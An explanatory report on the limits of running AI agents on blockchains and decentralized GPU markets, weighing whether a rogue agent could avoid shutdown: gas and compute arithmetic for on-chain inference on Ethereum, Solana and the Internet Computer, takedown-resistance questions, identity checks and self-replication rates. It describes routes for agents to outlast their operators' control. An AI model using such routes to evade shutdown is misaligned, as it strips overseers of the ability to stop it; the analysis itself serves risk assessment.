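# Decentralized GPU marketplaces and the limits of running AI on a blockchain

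## What an AI agent needs to keep running, and which parts a blockchain can hold

A blockchain is a public record that many independently owned computers keep identical copies of and extend by agreeing on each new entry. Bitcoin uses one to record payments. Ethereum, the best-known general-purpose blockchain, also runs smart contracts, which are programs stored in the shared record alongside the balances. In decentralized GPU marketplaces, independent owners rent out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most large AI models run, and a blockchain records or settles the deals.

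An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and ordinary software carries it out, such as by running code, sending a message or paying a bill. Most agents run on servers that a company can switch off. Some researchers now ask whether an agent could run on infrastructure that no company or government can switch off, and what would happen if a rogue agent, one outside the control of its developer or any other responsible person, did so. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper about agents that outlive their owners, treats much of the answer as settled, stating that decentralized networks already provide "permissionless compute", which anyone, including a smart contract, can buy without the consent of a company or government.

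How far that is true depends on which part of the agent one has in mind.

### The parts of an agent

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete working copy of an agent as the model's weights, the application code and the runtime environment. The weights are the numbers that training produced. The application code is the control program that passes text to the model, reads the output and calls tools. The runtime environment is the software that the model and the control program need to run. Someone must also supply hardware, a network connection and money to keep the copy running.

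| Need | What it consists of | Can an Ethereum contract supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A file, usually of several gigabytes or more | No; it can store a short fingerprint of the file |
| GPU time | Inference: running the model to produce output, one token (a piece of text) at a time | No |
| A computer for the control program | An ordinary server, with no GPU | No, apart from a few fixed rules |
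| Memory and files | Notes, logs, documents, saved work | Small records only |
| Network access | A connection to websites, email and other services | No |
| Money | A balance that pays for everything else | Yes |

The Internet Computer, a blockchain that gives each contract far more memory, is a partial exception for small models.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write a similar list as a bill. Over a given period, an agent pays its own way if its expected revenue covers its operating cost:

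$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

R is revenue. The costs are, in order, inference, outside tools and model interfaces, rented computers and storage, blockchain transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. Only the transaction fees pay for something that a blockchain itself supplies. The rest goes to people and companies who own machines or sell services, and any of them can stop selling. Qu and colleagues point out that shutting down the host can disable an agent whatever its balance, so an agent with a single host is fragile.

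### Replicated execution

*Introduction to smart contracts*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, describes a contract as code and data at an address on the chain, with its own balance. Nobody operates it from day to day. A user sends a transaction that names one of its functions, and the function runs as written. The page's example is a vending machine that sells cupcakes for at least one ether (Ethereum's crypto token) each and rejects any purchase that pays less.

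Unlike a program on a server, a contract runs on every one of the blockchain's validators, the computers that maintain it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that joins the two fields, compares a blockchain to a bulletin board where people can add messages but not remove them. The validators first agree on the order of the messages. Then, in a process called replicated execution, each validator independently executes every transaction by the same fixed rules, so they all arrive at the same balances and contract data.

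A contract on a blockchain is very hard to remove. A company or court would have to get it deleted from a great many machines with different owners in different countries, and a validator that dropped it alone would no longer agree with the rest of the network. The contract's author cannot recall it either. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites the famous exception. In 2016 an attacker drained money from The DAO, an investment fund built as a smart contract. The remedy was a hard fork, a change to the whole network's rules that its operators adopt by installing new software, and the decision was contested even with so much money at stake.

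Even if nobody can delete a contract, its owner may be able to control or stop it. In the vending machine contract, only the owner can restock the cupcakes, and a developer can add stronger powers, such as a switch that pauses all sales.

Replication also makes the contract expensive to run. If a thousand validators maintain a chain, each calculation runs a thousand times, and the users pay for it. Ethereum measures this work in gas, which *Gas and fees*, another page of the documentation, defines as the unit of computational effort. The sender of a transaction pays for every unit used. Ethereum also limits the gas in each transaction and each block so that neither spam nor an endless loop can tie up the network. Allen and colleagues write that computation on a chain can cost several orders of magnitude more than the same work in a commercial cloud, and they judge that running AI models on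 a chain is not economically feasible.

A second obstacle for large models is that validators must all get exactly the same result. *What Makes AI on Blockchain Hard?*, an undated draft on the forum of DFINITY, which develops the Internet Computer, gives the example of three honest computers that put the same question to the same language model. They get three differently worded answers, so the network cannot agree on a result. Turning off the deliberate randomness in a model's output removes most of the variation, but parallel work on a GPU can still produce small differences, and the draft warns that even a rare disagreement is enough to endanger consensus. A commenter on the forum disagrees in part, arguing that a carefully programmed GPU can be deterministic and that the practical problem is how much GPU models and generations differ. The commenter's point about cost will probably hold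 for longer. Engineers design AI hardware to drive costs down, but replication multiplies the cost of running a model.

Designers of blockchain applications therefore leave heavy computation to machines outside the chain and have the result reported back.

### Money, records and rules

Of the agent's six needs, money fits a blockchain best. A wallet's private key is a secret number used to sign its transactions. Whoever has the key can spend the wallet's money without having to identify themselves to a bank or get its approval. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary finance, where institutions must identify their customers and can freeze accounts or halt payments.

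Marino and Juels point out that an agent's crypto can still be controlled through the exchanges that convert tokens into ordinary currency and through custodial wallets, for which a company keeps the keys. Stablecoin issuers also have control on the chain itself. Payment systems for agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, which are crypto tokens whose value follows the dollar. Allen and colleagues note that the two large issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze balances and do so at the request of sanctions authorities. An agent that keeps its savings in a stablecoin to avoid price swings therefore depends on the issuer not freezing them.

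Small records and simple rules fit on a chain too. A contract can store the fingerprint of a set of weights, so anyone can check a downloaded copy against it. A contract can also cap daily spending, or require four of seven key holders to sign before any money moves. Ethereum's documentation gives the maximum contract size as 24 kilobytes, which is ample for such rules.

On Ethereum, however, such a contract does nothing until someone or something outside the chain sends a transaction and pays the gas. The contract cannot look up a web page, so it gets outside data from oracles, which are services that post data to the chain. The agent's reading, deciding and writing all happen on some other computer.

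Allen and colleagues list the idea that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous as one of the field's common misconceptions. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, or resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet increases neither. It lets software make payments without a human approving each one, which a conventional payment service can also do, and the server's administrator can still switch the agent off.

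### Closed models and open weights

An agent that uses a closed model never has a copy of the weights. Its control program sends text over the internet to the model developer's API, and the developer's machines send back the answer. The agent's operator doesn't have to pay for a GPU, but the developer can cut the agent off at any time.

A cut-off of this kind occurred in June 2026. The US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, effective immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) published the log of a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute on the evening of June 12. The call at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time succeeded, and the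 next one, at 6:59, returned an error that recommended an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on July 1.

An agent that could switch to Opus 4.8 would have lost some ability but kept running, so the episode is evidence of how fast a developer can withdraw a model, but weaker evidence that withdrawal stops an agent. The effect depends largely on how many alternative models the agent has. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that almost all relied on three families of closed models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They warn of potential single points of failure, though nine of the 30 let the user choose among models from different providers. Their sample consists of mainstream commercial products, and someone building an agent to resist shutdown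 would presumably choose models differently.

The obvious choice would be an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The developer has no technical way to recall copies once people have them. The agent still needs someone's hardware, so its operator must either rent a GPU with enough memory by the hour or buy the model's output from a company that hosts it. A hosting company can refuse a customer, just as the developer of a closed model can, but several companies may host the same open-weight model, so a refused customer can take the same prompts and control program to a competitor.

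### Takedown resistance as three questions

Takedown resistance is the degree to which a service keeps running when a company, a court or a government wants it stopped. The word "decentralized" is a poor guide to it. Allen and colleagues observe that many projects in the crypto world are "decentralized in name only". Three questions give a better reading of any particular system:

1. Who can refuse the customer?
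2. Who can stop a job that is already running?
3. What survives the loss of one machine?

The company that runs an ordinary cloud server can shut a customer out or halt the customer's program, and whether the program survives the loss of the machine depends on whether the customer keeps copies elsewhere. On Ethereum, no single validator can shut a user out of a contract for long, nobody can halt the contract unless its code allows it, and losing one machine doesn't affect it. A rented GPU can combine features of both. There may be nobody who can bar a customer from every machine in the market, but the provider who owns the machine running the job can still stop it.

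Many customers reach a network through a gateway, a website or programming interface that a company usually runs. The gateway can block a customer whom the network would accept, so the first question often needs separate answers for the gateway and the network.

The third question has a different answer for each of the agent's parts. Money on a chain survives the loss of a server, and so do open weights that others have downloaded. The agent's notes survive up to the last backup. If the only copy of the private key was on the lost machine, the balance stays on the chain permanently, but nobody can spend it.

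In the model by Qu and colleagues, a line of copies persists if new copies start running faster than others shut them down, or λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>. Every new copy needs a machine, so λ<sub>spawn</sub> depends on how often somebody accepts the agent as a customer.

### Grades of identity check

A seller can refuse a particular customer only if it can tell that customer from others. Businesses call identifying customers before serving them "know your customer", or KYC. These checks differ widely in strength.

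The weakest way to identify a customer is by wallet alone. The customer signs with a private key and pays, and the seller sees only an address and its payment history. The customer is not fully anonymous, because that history is public and an exchange may know who owns the address. An email login gives the seller an account it can close, but proves only that somebody controls the mailbox. A payment card is stronger evidence because a bank has normally identified the cardholder already, so the seller can rely on the bank's check without seeing the documents. The strongest evidence is a passport or company registration that the seller, or a firm it hires, has examined and matched to the customer.

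Each grade supports different rules. A seller needs only a wallet check to block a known address, but needs documents to enforce a rule about nationality, as Anthropic's difficulty in June 2026 shows.

Even a document check shows only who the customer is, not what the customer's software is doing. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes further checks called "Know Your Agent". The first requires the agent's persistent identifier, its operator, and the legal person ultimately responsible for it, which a rogue agent by definition does not have.

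## Ethereum: why a language model does not fit in a block

Of the six things an agent needs, GPU time is the one an Ethereum contract is least able to supply. A language model mostly multiplies and adds, and a contract can do both, but even a small model does so many multiplications that producing a single token would take all of Ethereum's capacity for nearly half an hour.

### Gas prices and gas limits

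Contracts run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), a simple computer that every node on the network simulates in software. A contract is a list of instructions for this machine, and each instruction costs gas. *Opcodes for the EVM*, a reference table on Ethereum's website, lists 3 gas for an addition and 5 for a multiplication. The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that coordinates much of Ethereum's development, lists the same amounts in its specification *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Gas*. Each transaction also costs a flat 21,000 gas.

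A new block of transactions arrives every 12 seconds, and every node has to re-execute all of it. If blocks took too long to check, slower machines would fall behind and only people with expensive hardware could take part. The gas limit prevents this by capping the work in each block. The Ethereum Foundation's *EIP-8037*, a short note on a planned price change, illustrates the arithmetic with round numbers. If nodes process 10 million gas a second and have three seconds, a block can hold 30 million gas. With five seconds, it could hold 50 million.

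The actual limit in late 2026 is about 60 million gas per block. Validators set it by vote, and The Defiant's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Enters Final Devnet Phase With 200M Gas-Limit Target* reports that they coordinate around a value in the 60 million range. A document on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, where developers publish numbered proposals (EIPs) for changing the protocol, also recommends that makers of node software adopt 60 million as the default.

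A second limit applies to each transaction. Until late 2025, one transaction could fill a block. *Fusaka Update* (Wahrstätter, 2025) explains that this created a risk of denial-of-service attacks and hindered parallel processing of transactions. EIP-7825, which took effect with the Fusaka upgrade in December 2025, therefore caps a transaction at 16,777,216 (2<sup>24</sup>) gas. The *EIP-7825 Empirical Report* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals, 2025) examines about 252 million transactions from a six-month period before the cap and finds that it would have affected only 0.0383% of them. People use Ethereum for payments and trades, which need very little arithmetic.

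### The cost of one token

A language model with 1 billion parameters is small by current standards. To produce one token, it multiplies nearly every parameter by some number and adds the product to a running total, so each token takes about 1 billion multiply-adds.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 1 billion × (5 + 3) | 8 billion |
| Full blocks | 8 billion ÷ 60 million | 133 |
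| Time | 133 blocks × 12 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Transactions of maximum size | 8 billion ÷ 16,777,216 | 477 |

During those 27 minutes, nobody else could use Ethereum. A gaming GPU can run a model of this size at more than a hundred tokens a second, making it at least 160,000 times faster than the entire network. A 200-token reply would take Ethereum almost four days. Reading the prompt takes about as much computation per token as writing the answer. For a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token, each token would take more than 13 hours.

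The price in dollars depends heavily on the day because gas prices, quoted in gwei (billionths of an ether), swing widely. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* gives a median of 0.062 gwei on November 26, 2026, with ether at $1,692 on the page's ticker. At those prices, 8 billion gas costs 0.496 ether, or about $840 per token. A week later, the ticker on Basis Desk's *Ethereum Devs Set Glamsterdam Hoodi Fork for Dec. 15* (2026) showed 6.7 gwei, with ether at $1,559. At those prices, the same token would cost about $84,000, though Basis Desk generates its articles with AI and the gas figure is unconfirmed.

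The $840 estimate is too low for a buyer who fills 133 blocks in a row, because it assumes that the price of gas stays constant. Ethereum raises its base fee, the minimum price of gas, by up to 12.5% after each full block. Over 133 consecutive full blocks, the increases compound to a factor of about 6 million. To pay close to $840, the buyer would have to spread the computation of one token over days.

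The figure of 8 gas per multiply-add is also too low, because it covers only the arithmetic. Before the EVM multiplies a parameter by an input, it has to fetch both from memory. Each fetch uses 3 gas, and supplying its address uses another 3, so a multiply-add uses at least 20 gas.

Memory has a limit of its own. The Ethereum Foundation's specification gives the charge for *w* words of 32 bytes as

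$$3w + \frac{w^2}{512}$$

Above about 49 kilobytes, the squared term exceeds the linear one and makes up a growing share of the memory charge. A transaction that used its whole gas allowance on memory would get about 2.9 megabytes, while the model's weights take up around a gigabyte. The EVM also clears its memory when a transaction ends, so a contract that spreads the computation of one token over 477 transactions must write its intermediate results to permanent storage in each transaction and read them back in the next.

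### Storing the weights

At one byte per parameter, the example model's weights take up 1 gigabyte. No single contract can hold that much, but a developer could split the file across many contracts and store each piece as if it were program code.

Storing contract code takes 200 gas per byte, so a gigabyte takes 200 billion gas. A contract can hold at most 24,576 bytes, so a gigabyte needs about 40,700 contracts. Silva, Perez and colleagues (2025) calculate in *EIP-8037*, the formal proposal behind the Foundation's note, that one contract of maximum size requires 4,947,200 gas, including a fixed 32,000 for creating it. Sending the data to the network adds 16 gas per byte. The total is about 217 billion gas, which would fill 3,600 blocks and use the whole network's capacity for 12 hours. The transaction cap slows the job further because only three contracts of that size fit in one transaction.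 A commenter in *Eip 7825*, a thread on a forum for Ethereum developers, made a similar estimate of about 70 kilobytes of code per transaction.

At the November 26 price, uploading the gigabyte would cost roughly $23,000, paid once. The upload would take ten days if it used a twentieth of each block. Someone with enough money could therefore store a small model permanently on Ethereum, but they would gain little. Many ordinary computers already hold copies of open-weight models, and the weights would still need a machine to run on.

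Contracts normally keep their data in storage slots, which hold 32 bytes each. Filling a new slot uses 20,000 gas plus 2,100 for accessing it, so storing a gigabyte this way takes 691 billion gas, more than three times as much as storing it in contract code. Reading is the bigger problem. Each slot uses 2,100 gas the first time a transaction reads it, and generating each token requires all the model's weights. Reading all 31 million slots takes about 66 billion gas, eight times as much as the arithmetic. Loading the same weights from contract code takes about 0.2 billion.

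Sending the weights with every transaction would avoid storage. Ethereum's minimum charge for data-heavy transactions is 40 gas per non-zero byte, so each token would use up to 40 billion gas, compared with 8 billion for the arithmetic alone.

### Packing and other shortcuts

The EVM works on 256-bit integers, but a language model can run with 8-bit weights and inputs, so the calculation above leaves most of each 256-bit word unused. A programmer can put several weights in one word, with gaps between them, and multiply them all by the same input in a single instruction.

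The gaps limit the saving because they must be wide enough to keep one running total from spilling into the next. The product of two 8-bit numbers takes up to 16 bits, and a running total of 2,048 such products takes up to 27. A 256-bit word has room for nine 27-bit totals, so packing cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about nine, to roughly 15 blocks, or three minutes per token. But the weights must either be stored already spaced out, which takes about three and a half times the space, or be spaced out by extra instructions on every run. Less precise weights would allow somewhat more packing but would lower the quality of the output to some extent.

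A function called eth_call runs a contract on a single node and returns the answer without recording anything. Wahrstätter notes that the transaction cap doesn't apply to it, so a node owner could in principle run a language model this way. But only one machine would do the work, and its owner could refuse or stop the job, like the owner of any other server. The model would also run very slowly, because the node simulates a 256-bit computer in software.

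Ethereum's developers could instead add a precompile for matrix multiplication. Precompiles are functions built into the EVM, which already has them for operations such as hashing and checking signatures, and they run much faster than the same work written as a contract. A precompile for neural networks would remove the overhead of simulation. But every node would still have to do every multiplication and read the whole model for each token, so the precompile's gas price would have to reflect the slowest hardware that validators want to keep on the network.

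### What Glamsterdam changes

Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next major upgrade, will make larger blocks possible by giving nodes more time to execute each block and letting them process more transactions in parallel. Corcoran, Wedderburn and Fredrik (2026), in *Protocol Cluster Updates*, call 200 million gas per block a credible target once the upgrade is live. The Defiant explains that validators would raise the limit in steps as nodes proved able to handle it, so the upgrade itself doesn't impose that figure.

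At 200 million gas per block, a token from the example model takes 40 blocks (eight minutes) instead of 133. Addition and multiplication still use the same amount of gas. The Ethereum Foundation had considered changing how much gas computation uses, but *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026), its slides for a public meeting in June, marks that proposal "not needed". The transaction cap still applies to computation, so the token takes 477 transactions, as before.

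Some developers expect a gas limit above 200 million. Kim, who writes a newsletter on Ethereum's development, quotes a developer working on a central part of the upgrade who calls the official estimate too conservative. But no limit under discussion would let Ethereum produce even one token a second. That would take blocks of 96 billion gas, 1,600 times the present limit, or almost 11 billion with nine-fold packing. At 200 million gas and with packing, the whole network could produce about one token a minute.

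Glamsterdam makes storing data on Ethereum more expensive. Ethereum's "state" is the balances, code and storage slots that every node must keep at hand. In EIP-8037, Silva and colleagues report that the state took up about 340 gibibytes on a typical node in May 2025. New state per day doubled when validators raised the block limit from 30 to 36 million gas. Silva and colleagues warn that nodes will start to slow down once the database passes 650 gibibytes. At today's storage prices, much larger blocks would bring the database to that size within a few years, so the proposal raises the price of new state along with the block limit.

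| | Before Glamsterdam | After Glamsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Contract code, per byte | 200 gas | 1,530 gas |
| New 32-byte storage slot, before access charges | 20,000 gas | 97,920 gas |
| Maximum contract size | 24,576 bytes | 65,536 bytes |
| Contracts needed for 1 GB | about 40,700 | about 15,300 |
| Code charge for 1 GB | 200 billion gas | 1,530 billion gas |
| Full blocks for that charge | 3,333 (at 60 million gas) | 7,650 (at 200 million gas) |

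The new prices come from the Ethereum Foundation's specification, and the new contract size comes from the Foundation's *glamsterdam-devnet-7 spec*, the plan for a test network in July 2026. EIP-8037 also meters storage separately and exempts it from the transaction cap, so a developer can upload more in one transaction. But the code charge for a gigabyte of weights would fill more than twice as many blocks as it does now, even though the blocks would be over three times larger. At the November 26 gas price, the charge would rise from about $21,000 to $160,000.

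In early December 2026, Glamsterdam was not yet running on Ethereum's main network, but it had been live since October on Sepolia, a public test network. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* reports that developers called off an October test on a second test network, Hoodi, after a security firm warned that the new prices could break existing contracts. One developer at the Foundation estimated that around 15,000 contracts could be affected. The developers kept EIP-8037 anyway and, according to The Block, rescheduled the Hoodi test for December 15 without setting a date for the main network. CryptoPotato expects the main network upgrade in late January or early February 2027.

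### Solana

Ethereum is slow by design, so Solana, a faster blockchain, is a fairer test. Solana measures work in compute units, roughly one per instruction. A transaction can use at most 1.4 million units, and in July 2025 Solana raised its block limit to 60 million, with a new block about every 0.4 seconds. If each multiplication and each addition takes one unit, a token from the 1-billion-parameter model needs 2 billion units. That would fill 33 blocks and occupy the whole network for 13 seconds, which is about 120 times faster than Ethereum. Solana's developers have proposed a block limit of 100 million units, which would cut the time to eight seconds. Fetching the numbers from memory would roughly double these figures. Solana could therefore produce a few tokens a minute if nobody else used it. The transaction limit is a tighter constraint than on Ethereum, because each transaction has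 room for only 700,000 multiply-adds, so one token needs more than 1,400 transactions. The Internet Computer gives each contract a far larger budget and does run small language models.

### Exact reproducibility

Giving every validator a GPU to speed up the arithmetic would be expensive, and according to the draft on DFINITY's forum, GPUs don't reliably produce identical results.

The cause is rounding. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

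A GPU splits each long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial totals. How it divides the work depends on the chip, the software version and often the number of requests it is handling at once. Two machines that both run the model correctly can therefore get results that differ in the last digit. This usually doesn't change the text a reader sees, but occasionally two candidate tokens have almost equal scores and the difference determines which one the model picks. Everything after that token can then differ too, because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

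People who only want a good answer can ignore small rounding differences between GPUs, but validators can't, because they compare hashes (short fingerprints of the chain's data) and a single differing bit produces a completely different hash. Other validators couldn't distinguish a validator whose GPU rounded differently from one that had cheated.

The EVM avoids the problem because it has only integers, and integer sums come out the same in any order. A language model can use integers too, if its developer converts the weights and replaces functions such as exponentials with fixed approximations. GPUs can do integer arithmetic. Engineers can also keep floating-point numbers and fix the order of operations, though this usually slows the computation. So the commenter on DFINITY's forum who called determinism achievable is probably right. But every validator would have to run the same carefully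 tested software, and each would still have to repeat the whole computation. Proof systems avoid this repetition by having one machine do the work and a contract check the result.

### Models that do fit

Much smaller models run on Ethereum without difficulty. At 20 gas per multiply-add, a single transaction can perform about 840,000 multiply-adds, enough to run a model with about 840,000 parameters. Careful packing could raise that to a few million.

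A standard teaching example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. It takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels, passes it through a layer of 30 artificial neurons, and gives a score to each of the ten digits. The network has 23,860 parameters, which fit in a single maximum-size contract at one byte each. Classifying an image takes about half a million gas, 3% of what a transaction may use. At the November 26 price, that costs about five cents, and storing the parameters costs less than a dollar. Simple models for scoring a loan or flagging a suspicious payment are often even smaller.

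Hobbyists have also trained language models at this scale, with about 260,000 parameters, to write very simple children's stories. One token from such a model takes at least 5.2 million gas, so a transaction could produce three tokens and a full block could hold eleven. A story of 200 tokens would fill 17 blocks and cost around $110. A model that size can't follow instructions or write working code, so it would be no use for choosing an agent's next step.

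## The Internet Computer: small language models that do run on-chain

The Internet Computer's nodes have run language models with several billion parameters inside smart contracts, with every node in a group repeating the whole calculation and agreeing on the output. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim in *AZR*, a paper on verifying AI output for blockchains, that re-executing AI inference on every validating node is infeasible. *AZR* uses Ethereum as its example.

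### Canisters and subnets

The Internet Computer's smart contracts, called canisters, each combine a program with its memory. *Enabling Bitcoin Smart Contracts on the Internet Computer* (2025) describes how the network divides its nodes into groups called subnets. Each canister runs only on the nodes of one subnet. A subnet often has just 13 nodes, so 13 machines repeat each calculation, compared with thousands on Ethereum.

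Each node also does the work more efficiently. Developers compile canisters to WebAssembly, an instruction format that the node translates into its processor's native instructions. WebAssembly supports floating-point numbers and SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. The nodes use CPUs and always perform a canister's additions in the same order, so rounding doesn't cause the disagreements that make GPUs risky for consensus.

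Canisters can also start work on their own by setting a timer that runs their code later, whereas on most smart contract platforms only a user can trigger a contract. They can send requests to websites and APIs too. The control program of a simple agent could therefore run in a canister every hour, send text to a commercial model and act on the answer. To stop depending on the company that sells the model, the agent would have to run a model on the network as well.

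### The instruction budget

An update call is a request that every node in the subnet executes. The Internet Computer limits each update call to 40 billion WebAssembly instructions, according to the *Resource limits* page of its official documentation. In November 2024, an earlier version of the page, *Resource constraints and limits*, still listed 20 billion. The nodes spread a long call over several rounds so that other canisters can run too. The target speed is 2 billion instructions a second per thread, and a canister has only one thread for update calls, so a call that uses all 40 billion instructions takes about 20 seconds.

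Few answers fit in one call, so the user's software makes a series of update calls, as a developer explains in *Technical Working Group*, a forum thread on scalability. After each call, the canister saves the model's intermediate results for the conversation, and the next call loads them and continues the text.

How many tokens fit in a call was the subject of a 2026 paper. Aerni, Fluck and Becker, in *On-chain LLM inference under instruction budgets, measured live on ICP mainnet*, tested 11 language models from eight families and arrived at a simple law:

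$$\text{tokens per call} \approx \frac{B}{\alpha \times 2P}$$

B is the budget of 40 billion instructions, and P is the number of parameters. The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. α is the number of instructions the software needs for each of those operations. It was about 1.53 across the 11 models, or roughly three instructions per multiply-add.

To check the law, Aerni and colleagues left out one architecture at a time, fitted α to the others and predicted its results, with an average error of 7.7%. Under this law, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 1.5 seconds per token, about a thousand times faster than the same model would run on Ethereum using the network's entire capacity.

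### Better software, same hardware

α depends on the software, and Aerni and colleagues show how much by running one model file in two programs. The model was Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its weights stored at 8 bits each. The existing program for running language models in canisters, llama_cpp_canister, produced 10 tokens per call. Their modified version produced 29. The weights and the instruction budget were identical.

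The maintainer of llama_cpp_canister read the published code and traced the gap to the program's old copy of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source inference engine. That copy had no SIMD code for 8-bit weights on WebAssembly, so it multiplied numbers one at a time. After upgrading to a recent copy, the maintainer raised the token limit until the call ran out of instructions, and measured 28 tokens per call on the live network.

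This replication confirms the speed-up, but it covers only one model and uses the same improved code, so it is weak evidence that the law holds for other sizes. In *Llama.cpp on the Internet Computer*, another forum thread, the maintainer lists results from before the upgrade for models of different sizes. A model with 135 million parameters produced 40 tokens per call, and most versions of one with 1.78 billion produced 3. The larger model is about 13 times the size and produced about a thirteenth of the tokens, as the law predicts. A second developer in the thread reports 22 tokens per call for Qwen 3 0.6B, which matches the law almost exactly, and 50 for a 360-million-parameter model, where the law predicts only 36. The law seems to be a good rule of thumb, though well-tuned software may beat it.

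Aerni and colleagues first reported that matrix multiplication accounts for 98.7% of the computation in generating text. After the maintainer quoted the figure, Aerni and colleagues replied that the published data for it came from a single model with 70 million parameters, and they added measurements of five more configurations. The share was 95.6% to 98.5% for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and 75% for Mamba, which uses a different design. For most models, the advice to developers is still to make matrix multiplication more efficient, because improving anything else would have little effect.

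One way to do this is to use ternary weights, which take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Multiplying a number by such a weight means adding it, subtracting it or ignoring it. Aerni and colleagues wrote SIMD code for ternary weights and ran two models from TriLM, a family trained with such weights from the start. α fell to about 1.00 for both models, which have 560 million and 3.9 billion parameters. By the law, the larger model produces about five tokens per call. The output was byte-for-byte identical on a local test machine, the 13-node Swiss Subnet and a standard subnet of the main network.

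Ternary weights help only if the developer trained the model to use them. Skipping individual weights that happen to be zero can be tried on any model, but Aerni and colleagues prove that it increases the computation required by the integer code they measured.

### Larger models

The law gives a quick estimate for models that nobody has yet run in a canister. The times in the table assume 2 billion instructions a second and exclude the time needed to save and load intermediate results between calls.

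| Parameters used per token | Tokens per call (α = 1.53) | Tokens per call (α = 1.00) | Time for 200 tokens (α = 1.53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26 | 40 | 2.6 minutes |
| 7 billion | 1.9 | 2.9 | 36 minutes |
| 49 billion | 0.27 | 0.41 | 4.2 hours |

The last row represents a very large open-weight model. Such models usually have a mixture-of-experts design, so they use only some of their parameters for each token. The law includes only these active parameters. With 49 billion of them, one token needs about 150 billion instructions, so a developer would have to split the calculation for each token across four calls. The existing software doesn't do this. Its maintainer says a model must produce at least one token per call, which at α = 1.53 rules out models with more than 13 billion active parameters.

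Aerni and colleagues report that at current model sizes, memory limits what a developer can deploy, rather than the cap of 40 billion instructions. A canister's working memory, the heap, holds 4 GiB for a 32-bit program and 6 GiB for a 64-bit one. At 8 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 7 GB and fits in neither. At 4 bits it takes up 3.5 GB, which leaves little space in a 32-bit canister for the program and its intermediate results. Larger models can still be too big for the heap with ternary weights. Interfaze's *Ternary Bonsai 27B Gguf* lists a ternary model with 27 billion parameters at 7.17 GB.

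Canisters also have a much larger store, called stable memory, which holds up to 500 GiB. But a single call can read at most 2 GiB from it, and an ordinary model needs all its weights for every token. A 7-billion-parameter model stored there at 4 bits would need two calls per token, although the instruction budget alone would allow almost two tokens per call. With 49 billion active parameters at 4 bits, the read limit would require 12 calls per token, three times as many as the instruction budget would. The inactive parameters need storage too, and in the largest models they outnumber the active ones many times over.

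*Execution errors*, a troubleshooting page for the Internet Computer, advises developers who reach the memory limit to split their data across several canisters. *Llama 3 8b is running on-chain!* describes how a developer did this with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, dividing it among 34 canisters that passed intermediate results to one another. The model ran with a latency of 100 to 200 seconds. The developer put the cost at $260,000 per million tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and kept the model closed to the public because of the expense. That version used no SIMD instructions, and the developer hoped that optimisation could reduce the cost tenfold, to $26,000 per million tokens, which would still be over 1,700 times the price of GPT-4o.

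### What an agent could do with these models

The models people actually run in canisters are at the bottom of this range. The maintainer of llama_cpp_canister reports that Qwen 2.5 0.5B runs smoothly in an application called funnAI. Another project uses Qwen 3 0.6B and a half-billion-parameter Falcon model for chat. The maintainer believes that developers can already build useful agents for narrow tasks this way if they write careful prompts. That is plausible for sorting messages into categories or choosing among a few fixed actions.

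General agent work is much more demanding because the agent has to plan a long task, write code that runs, notice its own mistakes and call tools in exactly the right format. Models of half a billion parameters are far weaker than the closed models behind most commercial agents, and Aerni and colleagues identify model quality as the limiting factor today. Their run of a 3.9-billion-parameter model from TriLM, a research family, shows that a somewhat larger model fits within the network's limits, but not that it is good at agent work.

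Reading prompts is also slow. An agent's control program typically gives the model thousands of tokens of instructions, notes and tool results before each step. In the maintainer's older measurements, reading a token took nearly as much computation as writing one. At 28 tokens per call, Qwen 2.5 0.5B would need about two hours to read a 10,000-token prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter model would need 30 hours. Saving intermediate results lets the model avoid rereading old text, but it must still read any new web page or document.

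Processing many input tokens together can reduce the computation needed for each one. Aerni and colleagues ran EmbeddingGemma, a 300-million-parameter model that converts text into lists of numbers for searching, at about 126 input tokens per call. Searching an agent's notes is therefore a more realistic use of a canister than generating the agent's next step.

### The service that passes prompts elsewhere

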